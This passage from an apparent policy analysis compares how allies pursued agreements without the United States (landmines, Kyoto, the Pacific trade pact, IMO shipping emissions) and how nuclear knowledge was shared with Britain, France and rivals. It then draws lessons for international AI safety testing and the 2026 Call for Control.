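Each of these would be more informative if it compared countries that Washington had threatened with similar countries that it had not. Otherwise a general change, such as growing fear of China or better European cloud services, could look like an effect of American pressure. The MATCH Act would be an especially clear test if Congress passed it, because the Dutch government would have to choose between accepting a large loss for ASML and finding out how much leverage the company's monopoly provides in a dispute with an ally.

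## Agreements made or kept without the United States

American allies have often had to decide whether to go ahead with an agreement that Washington did not want. The United States stayed out of the 1997 ban on landmines. It signed the Kyoto climate protocol and a Pacific trade agreement, then abandoned both. Since 2025 it has fought a plan to charge ships for their emissions. The landmine ban and the trade agreement did fairly well without the United States. Kyoto did poorly, and the shipping plan has not taken effect.

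### The landmine ban

In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a ban on antipersonnel mines. Such talks were usually held at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member could have blocked a treaty because decisions require consensus. The final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, required only a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, an exemption for mines that protect anti-tank mines, and a right to leave the treaty in wartime. The other governments refused, and President Clinton declined to sign. In December 122 countries signed, and the treaty took effect in March 1999.

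American practice changed anyway. The United States made its last antipersonnel mines in 1997. It has not used them since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from one in Afghanistan in 2002, and it became the largest funder of mine clearance. Bower (2015), in *Norms without the great powers*, argues that the treaty set a standard that non-members, including the United States, also felt pressure to meet. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of his later book, several governments outside the treaty came to accept a complete ban as an eventual goal, and even those that rejected it had to justify themselves in its terms. Some also promoted rival rules that would allow mines under certain conditions.

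The treaty doesn't fully explain American restraint, because the United States had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, four years before Canada's invitation. American policy also remained easy to reverse. Clinton promised to join by 2006 if the military found alternatives, and George W. Bush dropped that promise. Barack Obama limited the use of mines to Korea in 2014. Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine two years later. In December 2025 The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had scrapped Biden's policy. The ban therefore influenced American conduct for a quarter of a century, but it never bound a president who disagreed with it.

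The worst damage to the mine ban treaty came from Russia, which, like the United States, never joined it. In 2025 five American allies, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, gave notice that they would leave. They expected a Russian invasion force to use mines and wanted the same option. Doubts about American protection may have contributed, but the reason they gave was the threat from Russia.

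Campaigners later used the same approach for other weapons. According to *Changing History*, the landmine campaign's diplomatic methods made it easier to conclude later treaties on cluster munitions and arms transfers.

### How leaving Kyoto gave Russia a veto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for industrialised countries. It would take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, provided that the industrialised countries among them had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. These were the shares:

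| Country or group | Share of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| European Union (15 members at the time) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| All others | 13.8% |

At first, the protocol could take effect without countries responsible for up to 45% of these emissions, so no single country could block it. When Bush rejected it in March 2001, the highest share it could reach fell to 63.9%, only 8.9 percentage points above the 55% required. Russia could then block it, because without Russia the total could not exceed 46.5%. Japan's 8.5% was just too small for a veto, but Japan and Canada, which had 3.3%, could have blocked the protocol together.

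These countries used their new power in the talks later in 2001. Japan and Canada won generous credit for carbon that their forests absorb, and Russia got its forest allowance nearly doubled, from about 17 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia still waited three more years to ratify. By then more than 120 countries had ratified, but the industrialised ones among them accounted for only 44.2% of the emissions. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said this would help with Kyoto. Russia ratified in November, which raised the total to 61.6%, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

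Russia gave up little in return. Its industry had shrunk so much since 1990 that the country would meet its target without doing anything, and it could sell its spare emission allowances. The American exit had cost Russia money, because the United States would have been the largest buyer.

According to Brookings' *On Its Own*, Bush pronounced the Kyoto Protocol dead and expected Europe to set it aside. Instead, all 25 members of the enlarged European Union ratified it and persuaded other countries to do the same. Resentment of Washington seems to have helped the protocol survive, but it could not make up for the emissions the protocol did not limit. China and other developing countries had no targets, Canada left in 2011, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting those targets took effect on the day the period ended.

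A treaty limiting AI training could face a worse version of the same problem. If it had to be joined by countries with 55% of the AI computing power added since 2022, it could not take effect without the United States, because all other countries together have only 28%. A lower threshold might let it take effect while covering only about a quarter of the computing power it was meant to limit.

### The Pacific trade agreement

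Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016. Unless all of them ratified it within two years, it could take effect only if ratified by at least six members that together had at least 85% of the group's economic output in 2013. The United States had about 60% and Japan about 18%, so either could block it alone. Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, said in November 2016 that the agreement would be "meaningless" without the United States. Trump withdrew the United States from it three days after taking office.

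Japan then led the effort to save the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The remaining eleven countries incorporated the original text into a new agreement that would take effect once six of them had ratified it, whatever the size of their economies. They suspended 22 provisions, about half of them on intellectual property. Many of these, such as longer protection for the data behind new medicines, were American demands that the others had accepted in exchange for access to the American market. The agreement took effect on 30 December 2018, less than two years after the United States withdrew. Britain joined six years later.

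The Trans-Pacific Partnership was easier to save than the Kyoto Protocol because a tariff cut benefits the countries that make it, even if others stay out. The agreement lowered the price of Australian beef in Japan but not of American beef. American farmers complained about the disadvantage, and in 2019 the United States negotiated a smaller deal with Japan that removed much of it. Staying out of Kyoto gave American companies an advantage, because they avoided the cost of cutting emissions while their country shared any benefit to the climate.

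The eleven also made it easy for the United States to come back by suspending the provisions it had wanted rather than deleting them. The members can restore those provisions by consensus. So far, no American president has brought the country back into the agreement.

### Shipping emissions and the American threats

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, drafted its Net-Zero Framework to reduce the roughly 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions that come from ships. The framework would set a fuel standard that tightened over time and charge ships that exceeded it. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries switch to cleaner fuels. In April 2025 members approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States had left the talks and warned that it would retaliate for any fees on American ships.

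Formal adoption was due that October. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee. Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, describes delay tactics and procedural sabotage by the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers during the meeting. On the last day, members voted to adjourn for a year. The vote was 57 to 49, according to Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) attributes the motion to Saudi Arabia, while Offshore Energy (2025) writes that Singapore proposed it and Saudi Arabia called the vote.

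Adjourning required only a simple majority, while adopting the framework required two-thirds of the votes, which would have been 71 of the 106 cast on the adjournment. A government could therefore help stop the plan without voting against it. Argus Media notes that the 57 countries that voted to adjourn included some that had voted for the framework in April. Greece and Cyprus, two European Union members with large merchant fleets, abstained.

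It is hard to be sure how many votes the threats changed. Saudi Arabia and Russia had also opposed the framework in April, when it passed easily, so their opposition alone cannot explain the reversal. The main new factor was the American campaign, though some governments may also have looked more closely at the cost as the final decision approached.

The IMO (2025) announced that members would use the extra year to work towards consensus. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework was still largely intact in September 2026 after another round of talks, despite efforts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. At the next round, held in London in the week ending 4 December, the committee again held no vote on adopting the framework and agreed on an outline for a different text to replace it.

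Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) compares the outline with the original, which had two levels of emission targets and charged ships more the further they fell short. The outline starts with a single level that would later split into two, and it sets no figures for either. It also adds an option based on a proposal from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and others. Shipping companies that miss a target could invest in clean projects and keep the returns, so they could profit from missing it. One delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how this option was supposed to work.

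*Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the new rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks resume in April 2027. Washington has proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead of a charge.

Most members still wanted the original design, and the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for blocking it. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. By Gao's account, he said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree later on guidelines and on how to verify compliance. His concern is reasonable, because a shipping charge needs port officials in many countries to enforce it. But the search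 for unity also gave the opponents most of what they wanted. Tonga warned in a statement attached to the draft that it only postponed the main disputes until the next session. Tuvalu is considering going to the International Court of Justice.

Governments that support a global charge on shipping emissions can still impose their own. The European Union has charged ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports since 2024, and other large markets could do the same. Such charges would cover less of world shipping than a global one and would not raise money for a global fund, but they could be adopted without the votes of governments that Washington can threaten.

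### Other agreements and what researchers have found

Other agreements that the United States refused or left have had equally mixed results:

| Agreement | What the United States did | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | Left in 2020, returned in 2021, left again in January 2026 | No country followed the first exit; each member sets its own target, so the others could continue |
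| International Criminal Court (1998 statute) | Voted against the statute, signed it in 2000, renounced it in 2002 and later put sanctions on court officials | The court opened in 2002 and has about 120 members, but relies on governments to arrest suspects |
| WHO pandemic agreement (2025) | Left the talks in January 2025 and the World Health Organization (WHO) a year later | Members adopted it in May 2025, but postponed the difficult annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens |
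| Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms (2000) | Sought looser rules and has never joined | It took effect in 2003, and importing countries can apply it to American crops |
| Inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention | Rejected the draft in July 2001 | The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors |

The political scientist Caroline Fehl (2008) examines why European governments sometimes go ahead without the United States and sometimes give way, comparing arms control disputes over landmines, small arms and inspections for biological weapons. She tests four explanations: how well the Europeans expected a treaty to work, rivalry with the United States, a habit of deciding by consensus, and pressure from activists. The Europeans cared most about whether the treaty would work, but they were reluctant to abandon consensus, which pushed them towards compromise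 even when a stronger treaty was possible. Activists could overcome that reluctance, as they did on landmines. In *Living with a Reluctant Hegemon* (2011), Fehl adds the Kyoto Protocol and the International Criminal Court, and argues that neither the balance of power nor a weighing of benefits and drawbacks is enough to explain the governments' choices.

The 2026 shipping talks fit her account well. A majority favoured the stronger text but accepted a weaker one so that no one would leave.

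The dispute over biological weapons is the closest of Fehl's cases to AI. Governments had spent six years drafting a system of declarations and visits to laboratories. Washington argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheater and would expose secrets of its biodefence programme and biotechnology companies. Both objections also apply to inspections of AI data centres. The Europeans could have adopted the system without the United States, but it would then have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry, and they gave up. *Arms Control*, a study of transatlantic disputes, holds Washington responsible for blocking agreement on inspections and small arms, although governments did adopt a non-binding programme on small arms in 2001.

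*Cooperating without America* (Brem and Stiles, 2008) collects six cases: landmines, the Kyoto Protocol, the International Criminal Court, the Cartagena Protocol, child soldiers and small arms. Its contributors ask which of three theories best explains each outcome. Realism stresses power, liberalism stresses shared interests and institutions, and constructivism stresses ideas about proper conduct. Because the book covers cases in which other countries did move forward, it can show how they did so but not how often such attempts fail. It does not cover the abandoned inspections for biological weapons.

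A larger study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), avoids that problem by counting failures as well. It examined 532 international organisations from 1909 to 2014 and then extended the data to 2020. An organisation counted as dead if it fell below three members, closed its headquarters or held no full meeting for ten years. By that definition 136 died, only 7% of them after a member had withdrawn. The risk of death did not measurably rise when an ordinary member left, or when several members left at once.

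An organisation was an estimated five times as likely to cease to exist in the year after a founding member announced its exit, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 1.4 to 20 times. The exit might also be a symptom of trouble the organisation already had. Two founders, the United States and Brazil, left the International Tin Council in 1982, and it closed in 1990, but a collapse in demand for tin had made its job of supporting prices nearly impossible.

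Surprisingly, the study found that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. The suggested reasons are that the remaining members unite, reform the organisation or win the member back. For example, the UN's industrial development agency lost a quarter of its budget when the United States announced in 1995 that it would leave, but Britain and Germany stayed because the agency then reformed. The statistical evidence for a general benefit is weak, though. An average organisation had a 0.7% chance of dying in any year, so even if exits made no difference, one would expect fewer than one death in the year after the roughly 100 exits by powerful states in the data, and there would be about an even chance of none. The very large estimated effect suggests that there were none, which could easily be luck. A safer conclusion is that most organisations survive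 the loss of a powerful member, as 44 of 51 did.

The study also reports that the United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, that all 12 survived, and that it rejoined six. The tin council is evidently not among them. A later policy brief by the same researchers, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), adds that roughly nine in ten threats to withdraw are not carried out. It also warns that powerful countries can lead others to leave. After Britain left the industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries followed within five years.

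Survival is a low standard, since an organisation can keep its headquarters and meetings while achieving very little. The finding about founders is the most worrying for AI safety, because the United States was a founding member of the testing network NAAIMES. NAAIMES has no treaty, so it is not the kind of organisation covered in the study, but a founder's exit could still hurt it for the reasons given there, such as lost leadership and legitimacy.

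The policy brief also suggests that a departure can help. It says countries probably could not have reached such a broad and binding pandemic agreement if the United States had still been negotiating. This is possible but hard to test. Negotiators had settled parts of the text before the United States left, and they postponed one of the hardest questions.

### When an agreement can do without Washington

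Three conditions explain most of the differences among these cases: outsiders cannot undermine the agreement, members benefit even if outsiders never join, and the United States is indifferent rather than hostile.

| Agreement | Could outsiders spoil it? | Did members gain by themselves? | American attitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Mainly for members with a hostile neighbour | Yes, their own land became safer | Stayed out, but paid for clearance | Widely effective, now losing members near Russia |
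| Kyoto Protocol | Yes, by emitting more | Very little | Opposed, but did not punish members | Took effect, with a small impact |
| Pacific trade agreement | No | Yes, through lower tariffs | Mostly indifferent | Took effect and gained a member |
| Shipping framework | Only in part, because ports can apply the rules to any ship | Mainly the poorer members, through the fund | Hostile | Postponed twice and weakened |

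Whether outsiders can spoil an agreement depends on what it is supposed to achieve. Banning mines on a country's own territory means fewer farmers are maimed there whatever the United States does, but cutting emissions gives a country almost no protection from climate change unless the large emitters cut theirs too. Some agreements also need the absent power's help. According to E-International Relations' review, one reason the landmine ban changed behaviour more than the International Criminal Court did is that the court depends far more on the resources of powerful states, which can therefore obstruct it more easily.

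What members gain from an agreement determines whether they stay in it and affects how outsiders see it. Staying out of the Pacific trade agreement was expensive for American farmers, and the Cartagena Protocol affects American exporters because they want to sell to its members.

American hostility did the most harm when an agreement depended on undecided governments. Each IMO member has one vote, so the United States needed only a few dozen smaller countries to prefer a delay and did not have to change the minds of the framework's strongest supporters. The landmine ban and the Pacific trade agreement did not have this weakness, because the governments that wanted them could sign without the others. Kyoto was an intermediate case. It did not depend on a vote, but its 55% rule meant that it could not enter into force without Russia once the United States had refused to ratify it. Countries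 planning an AI agreement without the United States would therefore do better to start with those that are willing, and to avoid both consensus and high thresholds for entry into force.

Strain between the United States and its allies can thus strengthen or weaken cooperation among the allies. When Bush dismissed the Kyoto Protocol, he offended the Europeans without threatening them, and they worked harder to save it. In 2025 the United States threatened to punish individual countries, and the coalition for the shipping charge broke up. When the United States refuses to join an agreement or withdraws from one, its allies may be angry and free to act together, but when it threatens them, each has a reason to leave the effort to others.

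For AI, the first two conditions favour the less demanding kinds of cooperation. Allies that share test methods learn how to examine the models their own hospitals and banks use, even if the United States takes no part. Common standards can work as the Cartagena Protocol does if they apply to every model sold in a large enough market. Incident reporting is more like the International Criminal Court because it needs help from the United States. A limit on training is more like the Kyoto Protocol, since countries outside the agreement could undo it.

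The third condition is harder to judge because none of the AI declarations that other countries made in 2026 is binding, so they gave Washington little reason to retaliate. The shipping framework also met little American resistance at first. Washington began making threats when the framework was about to cost companies money, and it would probably do the same if an AI agreement was about to charge American developers or keep their models out of a market.

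## Nuclear cooperation between estranged allies and between rivals

Other governments can ban mines or cut tariffs without the United States, but they cannot share knowledge that only Americans have. Only Americans have much of the knowledge that testers need about frontier models, just as only they had much of what other countries wanted to know about nuclear weapons after 1945. The United States stopped sharing nuclear knowledge with Britain, an ally, in 1946. It secretly helped France a few years after France left NATO's military command, and it told the Soviet Union, a rival, how to lock its warheads.

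### Britain's twelve years outside

In 1941, Britain became the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later the American project had overtaken theirs, and the Americans were now the reluctant ones. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool the work and that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. In September 1944, at Hyde Park in New York, they added that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both agreed to end it.

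Hardly anyone in Washington knew about these promises. Roosevelt never told his government about the Hyde Park agreement, and after he died officials could not find the American copy. Congress did not learn of the Quebec agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

In November 1945 President Truman signed a new memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". Britain wanted help with building plutonium reactors. Truman answered that the words covered only basic science and that nobody had told him they meant more, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. American negotiators also worried that reactors in Britain would be exposed in a future war, and that the UN Charter would oblige them to register any new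 agreement, which might upset talks on international control of atomic energy.

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 settled the matter by making it punishable by death to pass on "restricted data", a category that included civilian information. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the bitterest argument in Congress was over whether civilians or soldiers should control the American programme, not over Britain. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill allowed some exchange with other countries. But in February 1946, while Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, went to prison for his part in it. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information".

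The break came from spying, promises that few people knew about, and a belief that America had a secret worth keeping, rather than from any great quarrel between the two governments.

The cutoff was never complete, because Washington still needed uranium. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Ore piled up in Britain, which could not yet use it, while the American programme ran short. In a new agreement of January 1948, Britain gave up its best leverage by letting the United States have most of the ore and surrendering its rights under the Quebec agreement, including its say over the use of the bomb. In return, the two countries and Canada agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. The 1946 act kept this exchange small, and Arneson admits that the United States was more restrictive in practice than Britain wanted.

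By then Britain was secretly building its own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had told colleagues in January 1947 that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. The first Soviet test, in 1949, led Britain to press for full collaboration again, but in February 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a senior scientist in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States exploded a thermonuclear device, so Britain was behind again and gained little from its own test.

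Cooperation was slowly recovering when Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States opposed the invasion, and relations fell to their lowest point since the war. Talks about coordinating bombing plans and stationing American missiles in Britain stopped, but they resumed early in 1957 under a new prime minister, Harold Macmillan. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which suggested that Soviet missiles were better than American ones. Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower proposing that their countries pool their efforts, and soon went to Washington. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958.

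Either Sputnik or Britain's hydrogen bomb could explain the repair. Sputnik is the more likely reason for Eisenhower's change of course, since he promised closer collaboration at the end of the October talks, about two weeks before the first successful British hydrogen bomb test on 8 November. But he needed Congress to amend the law, and Congress limited the exchange of weapons information to allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which only Britain had. Britain also had useful designs to share. At the first meetings the following August, the Americans described nine weapon designs and the British seven, some of which impressed the Americans.

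Friendship explains little of this. The two countries were on good terms when the break came, and they signed their closest nuclear agreement less than two years after Suez. Between the break and the agreement, Washington came to think it needed more help. The quarrel over Suez did have an effect, but that effect lasted months, while the law lasted twelve years.

Brown concludes that Britain built the bomb partly because it distrusted the United States, not only because it feared the Soviet Union. The American restriction, which was meant to protect a nuclear monopoly, therefore helped create a third nuclear power.

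The 1958 agreement has outlasted many later disputes. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports that a July 2024 amendment removed the end date for transfers of nuclear materials and equipment. Seven members of the British Parliament objected that this broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. Still, the relationship is not beyond doubt. In June, Kwong (2026) reminded Washington in *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* how much it gets from the arrangement.

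### Secret help for France

France's estrangement was more deliberate. President de Gaulle wanted nuclear weapons that did not depend on the United States. In 1964 the Johnson administration formally barred help for the French programme, and in 1966 de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command, though not out of the alliance. Earlier in the decade, France had also ended talks with the Americans on nuclear safety.

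Outsiders learned that the policy had changed only in 1989, when the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman published *The Covert French Connection*. More than 100 former officials he interviewed told him that the United States had been helping France with missiles, warheads and weapon safety since 1973. American law restricted the transfer of warhead designs, so officials had used "negative guidance". French scientists described their work or plans, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. The National Security Archive's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* compares this to a game of twenty questions.

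Both governments confirmed the cooperation within days but disputed what it meant. Washington said the cooperation had been confidential rather than covert and had broken no law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The French defence ministry insisted that its forces did not depend on foreign technology, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported.

Declassified American documents have since corrected parts of Ullman's account. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* dates President Nixon's decision to help France to February 1970, after a visit by de Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger believed that a better French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union. In March 1971 Nixon first approved only "minimal aid" to make existing French missiles more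 reliable, but not to develop new ones, along with talks on weapon safety.

The safety talks caused less argument in Washington than the missiles did. Kissinger described them as a political gesture to Paris that involved no major change in nuclear policy. Officials also hoped to learn more about the French arsenal. Even so, they first had to win over the congressional committee on atomic energy. Their instructions let them explain the principles of the electronic locks on American weapons but not the details. The talks finally began in June 1972.

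The documents only partly confirm that the United States gave France negative guidance on warheads. The French defence minister asked for it in 1973 and Kissinger was willing to discuss it, but in 1975 White House staff were still telling the French that the law was an obstacle. Ullman's sources may have known about later decisions that remain secret. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* notes that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who became president of France in 1974, mentioned the technique in his memoirs.

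Relations worsened again while this programme was running. In 1973 Kissinger proposed a "Year of Europe", which the French foreign minister saw as a scheme to weaken the European Community and draw France back into NATO. Kissinger hoped to use nuclear help to divide the Europeans, and wanted to make the French minister "drool" while giving him little. He complained that the Europeans had behaved as "hostile powers" during the Arab-Israeli war that October. An American envoy told the French that their policies were removing the political basis for military cooperation.

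The quarrel stopped discussion of the new subjects France had raised that summer. At the end of 1974 a Pentagon official called them "essentially dormant". But the missile help Nixon had already approved and the safety talks went ahead. In 1975 President Ford expanded the programme, although France had not rejoined NATO's command.

*Unfit for purpose*, a reassessment of French nuclear policy up to 1974, argues that the first generation of French nuclear forces lacked technical credibility despite outside help. The events of 1973 and 1974 are more useful than France's gains for judging whether cooperation survives strain. A serious quarrel in those years froze plans for more cooperation, but existing work continued.

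### Locks for the other side's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons in allied countries, where someone might seize one. The United States also had a reason to want Soviet weapons locked, since a missile fired at an American city by a rogue Soviet officer would do as much damage as one fired on Moscow's orders.

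The Kennedy administration therefore let the Soviet Union know how the locks worked. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton described the idea in a public speech. Bucknall and colleagues write that this was possible because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

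Later attempts to share such technology had mixed results, even though the leading nuclear power usually has an interest in safer foreign arsenals. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that the result depends on the technology. A country can share a simple device by describing it, but advanced locks sit deep inside a warhead's electronics. Installing one takes tacit knowledge, which specialists acquire through practice and cannot fully write down, so experts from both countries have to work together closely. That work may reveal the helper's designs or the recipient's weaknesses, and the recipient may end up with a hidden switch that disables its weapons. Ding argues that governments take those risks only when their technical experts have already built up trust.

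He compares four cases in which Washington considered helping:

| Country | Technology | Earlier ties between experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple locks | Few, but few were needed | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Advanced locks | Recent and thin | Withheld |
| Russia, 1990s | Complex warhead safety and security methods | Substantial | Shared |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Advanced locks | Thin | Withheld, though Washington paid for simpler security measures |

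The ties with Russia owed much to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. Scientists who met through the experiment helped organise the much larger cooperation that followed the Soviet collapse.

The pattern fits Ding's explanation, but four cases are too few to rule out the simpler one that political relations alone produced the results for advanced technology. US relations with Moscow were unusually good in the early 1990s, while those with Beijing were still suffering from the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Soviet case is harder to explain by politics alone, since the United States shared the simple locks at one of the worst moments of the Cold War.

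Through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which Congress created in 1991, the United States paid for secure storage, safer transport and the dismantling of missiles in the former Soviet Union. The programme helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up the nuclear weapons they had inherited. It had helped to deactivate about 7,600 warheads by the time its main agreement with Russia lapsed in 2013. The United States and Russia continued a narrower programme, but most of it ended after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, despite two decades of contact between their experts.

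Work with China has stopped and started in the same way. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn and the United States as ahead in everything. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in 1994 and ended in 1999, amid American accusations of Chinese spying. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI, an American non-profit organisation, rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, but experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Thorpe writes that the meeting showed there was still plenty to agree on. Such meetings keep people acquainted, but they do not give anyone the authority to hand over equipment or classified information.

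### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments owned nearly all nuclear weapons knowledge, and the 1946 act let Washington close off its share with a single vote. AI companies do much of the work of making frontier models safe, and they can publish a method or show it to a foreign tester without a treaty. Independent researchers also have wide contacts abroad, and weapons scientists in 1962 had nothing comparable. Bucknall and colleagues find that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country.

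This should make it harder for a political quarrel to stop AI safety cooperation. But university researchers who write papers together usually have no access to the most capable models. The interruptions to British testing in 2026 also showed that a government request can be enough to stop a private developer from sharing.

Safety is also harder to separate from capability in AI than in nuclear weapons. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, though it might make a government readier to put the bomb on alert. Some AI safety methods directly improve the product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind that people prefer. This makes models both better behaved and more useful, so a leading country that shared such a method might help a rival catch up.

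The French programme is a warning that a helper can convey a great deal without handing over a design. Telling a developer that a certain way of training a model is a dead end would save it time and computing power, even if the adviser said nothing about what works. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) starts from the precedent of the weapon locks but concludes that the United States may do better to avoid technical subjects with China and focus on protocols for managing risk and incident reporting. Allies already trust each other with more, so they do not need advice this strict, but a wary American official could apply the same reasoning to them.

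The nuclear cases differ most from AI in speed. Washington took about 16 months to answer France's first request for missile help, and the British waited twelve years for the law to change. A missile could stay in service for decades, so late help was still useful. Anthropic, by contrast, released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026. An allied testing team that lost access for even two years would return to models it had never studied and colleagues it no longer knew. If Ding is right about complex technology, governments also cannot create the necessary trust once a crisis has begun. RAND similarly argues that later cooperation may depend on contacts made now.

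A nuclear test is hard to hide, so Britain's tests in 1952 and 1957 could prove that it had the skills to be a useful partner, and the United States could see what its rivals had achieved. Training a dangerous AI model is easier to hide, which is a serious problem for a limit on training but less of one for sharing safety methods. The United States could not inspect Soviet warheads to see whether they had locks, but it still had reason to explain the idea because it lost almost nothing if the Soviets ignored it.

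This last point applies to AI as well, despite the differences between the two technologies. A government can reasonably give safety help to an estranged ally, or even a rival, when the help is simple, reveals little else and benefits the giver even if it gets nothing in return. A warning that a common safeguard has a particular flaw could meet those conditions. A duty to report every serious incident probably would not, because it requires trust on both sides. Joint testing of unreleased models is closer to the case of the advanced locks, because it needs experts who already know each other and governments that allow them to work together.

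The French case is another reason to start that kind of work before relations deteriorate, since officials may let an existing exchange continue when they would refuse to begin a new one. An early start does not guarantee that the work will survive. Congress ended an established partnership in 1946, and Russia did so after 2014. Britain, cut off in 1946, could build its own bomb, but an ally shut out of American AI testing would still have American models in its hospitals and banks.

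## A coalition of other countries on AI

Countries that use American AI models in their hospitals and banks, but have doubts about Washington, have good reason to organise among themselves. Some did so twice in the autumn of 2026. Norway and Finland launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call for Control) on 21 September, and on 9 November France won support from governments and companies for the "Paris Call for AI Safety and Security" (the Paris Call). The United States signed neither. If its quarrels with allies led to these texts, the strain has done cooperation on AI safety some good as well as harm. How much good depends on what the signatories promised and whether they would have acted anyway.

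### The Call for Control

The idea spread partly by text message. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wrote to Mark Carney of Canada, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI rules with Emmanuel Macron on St Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland.

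The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the leaders' three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
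- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders wanted binding measures. Their request for "mandatory" testing implies a law, but they addressed it to companies and did not promise to pass such a law themselves. They also gave no dates and did not say which capabilities would count as a threshold.

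Reports differ on how many countries signed. At the launch there were 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gives 22 countries, probably by counting the names. The Dutch government published its own version a day later, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission, so another country may have joined overnight.

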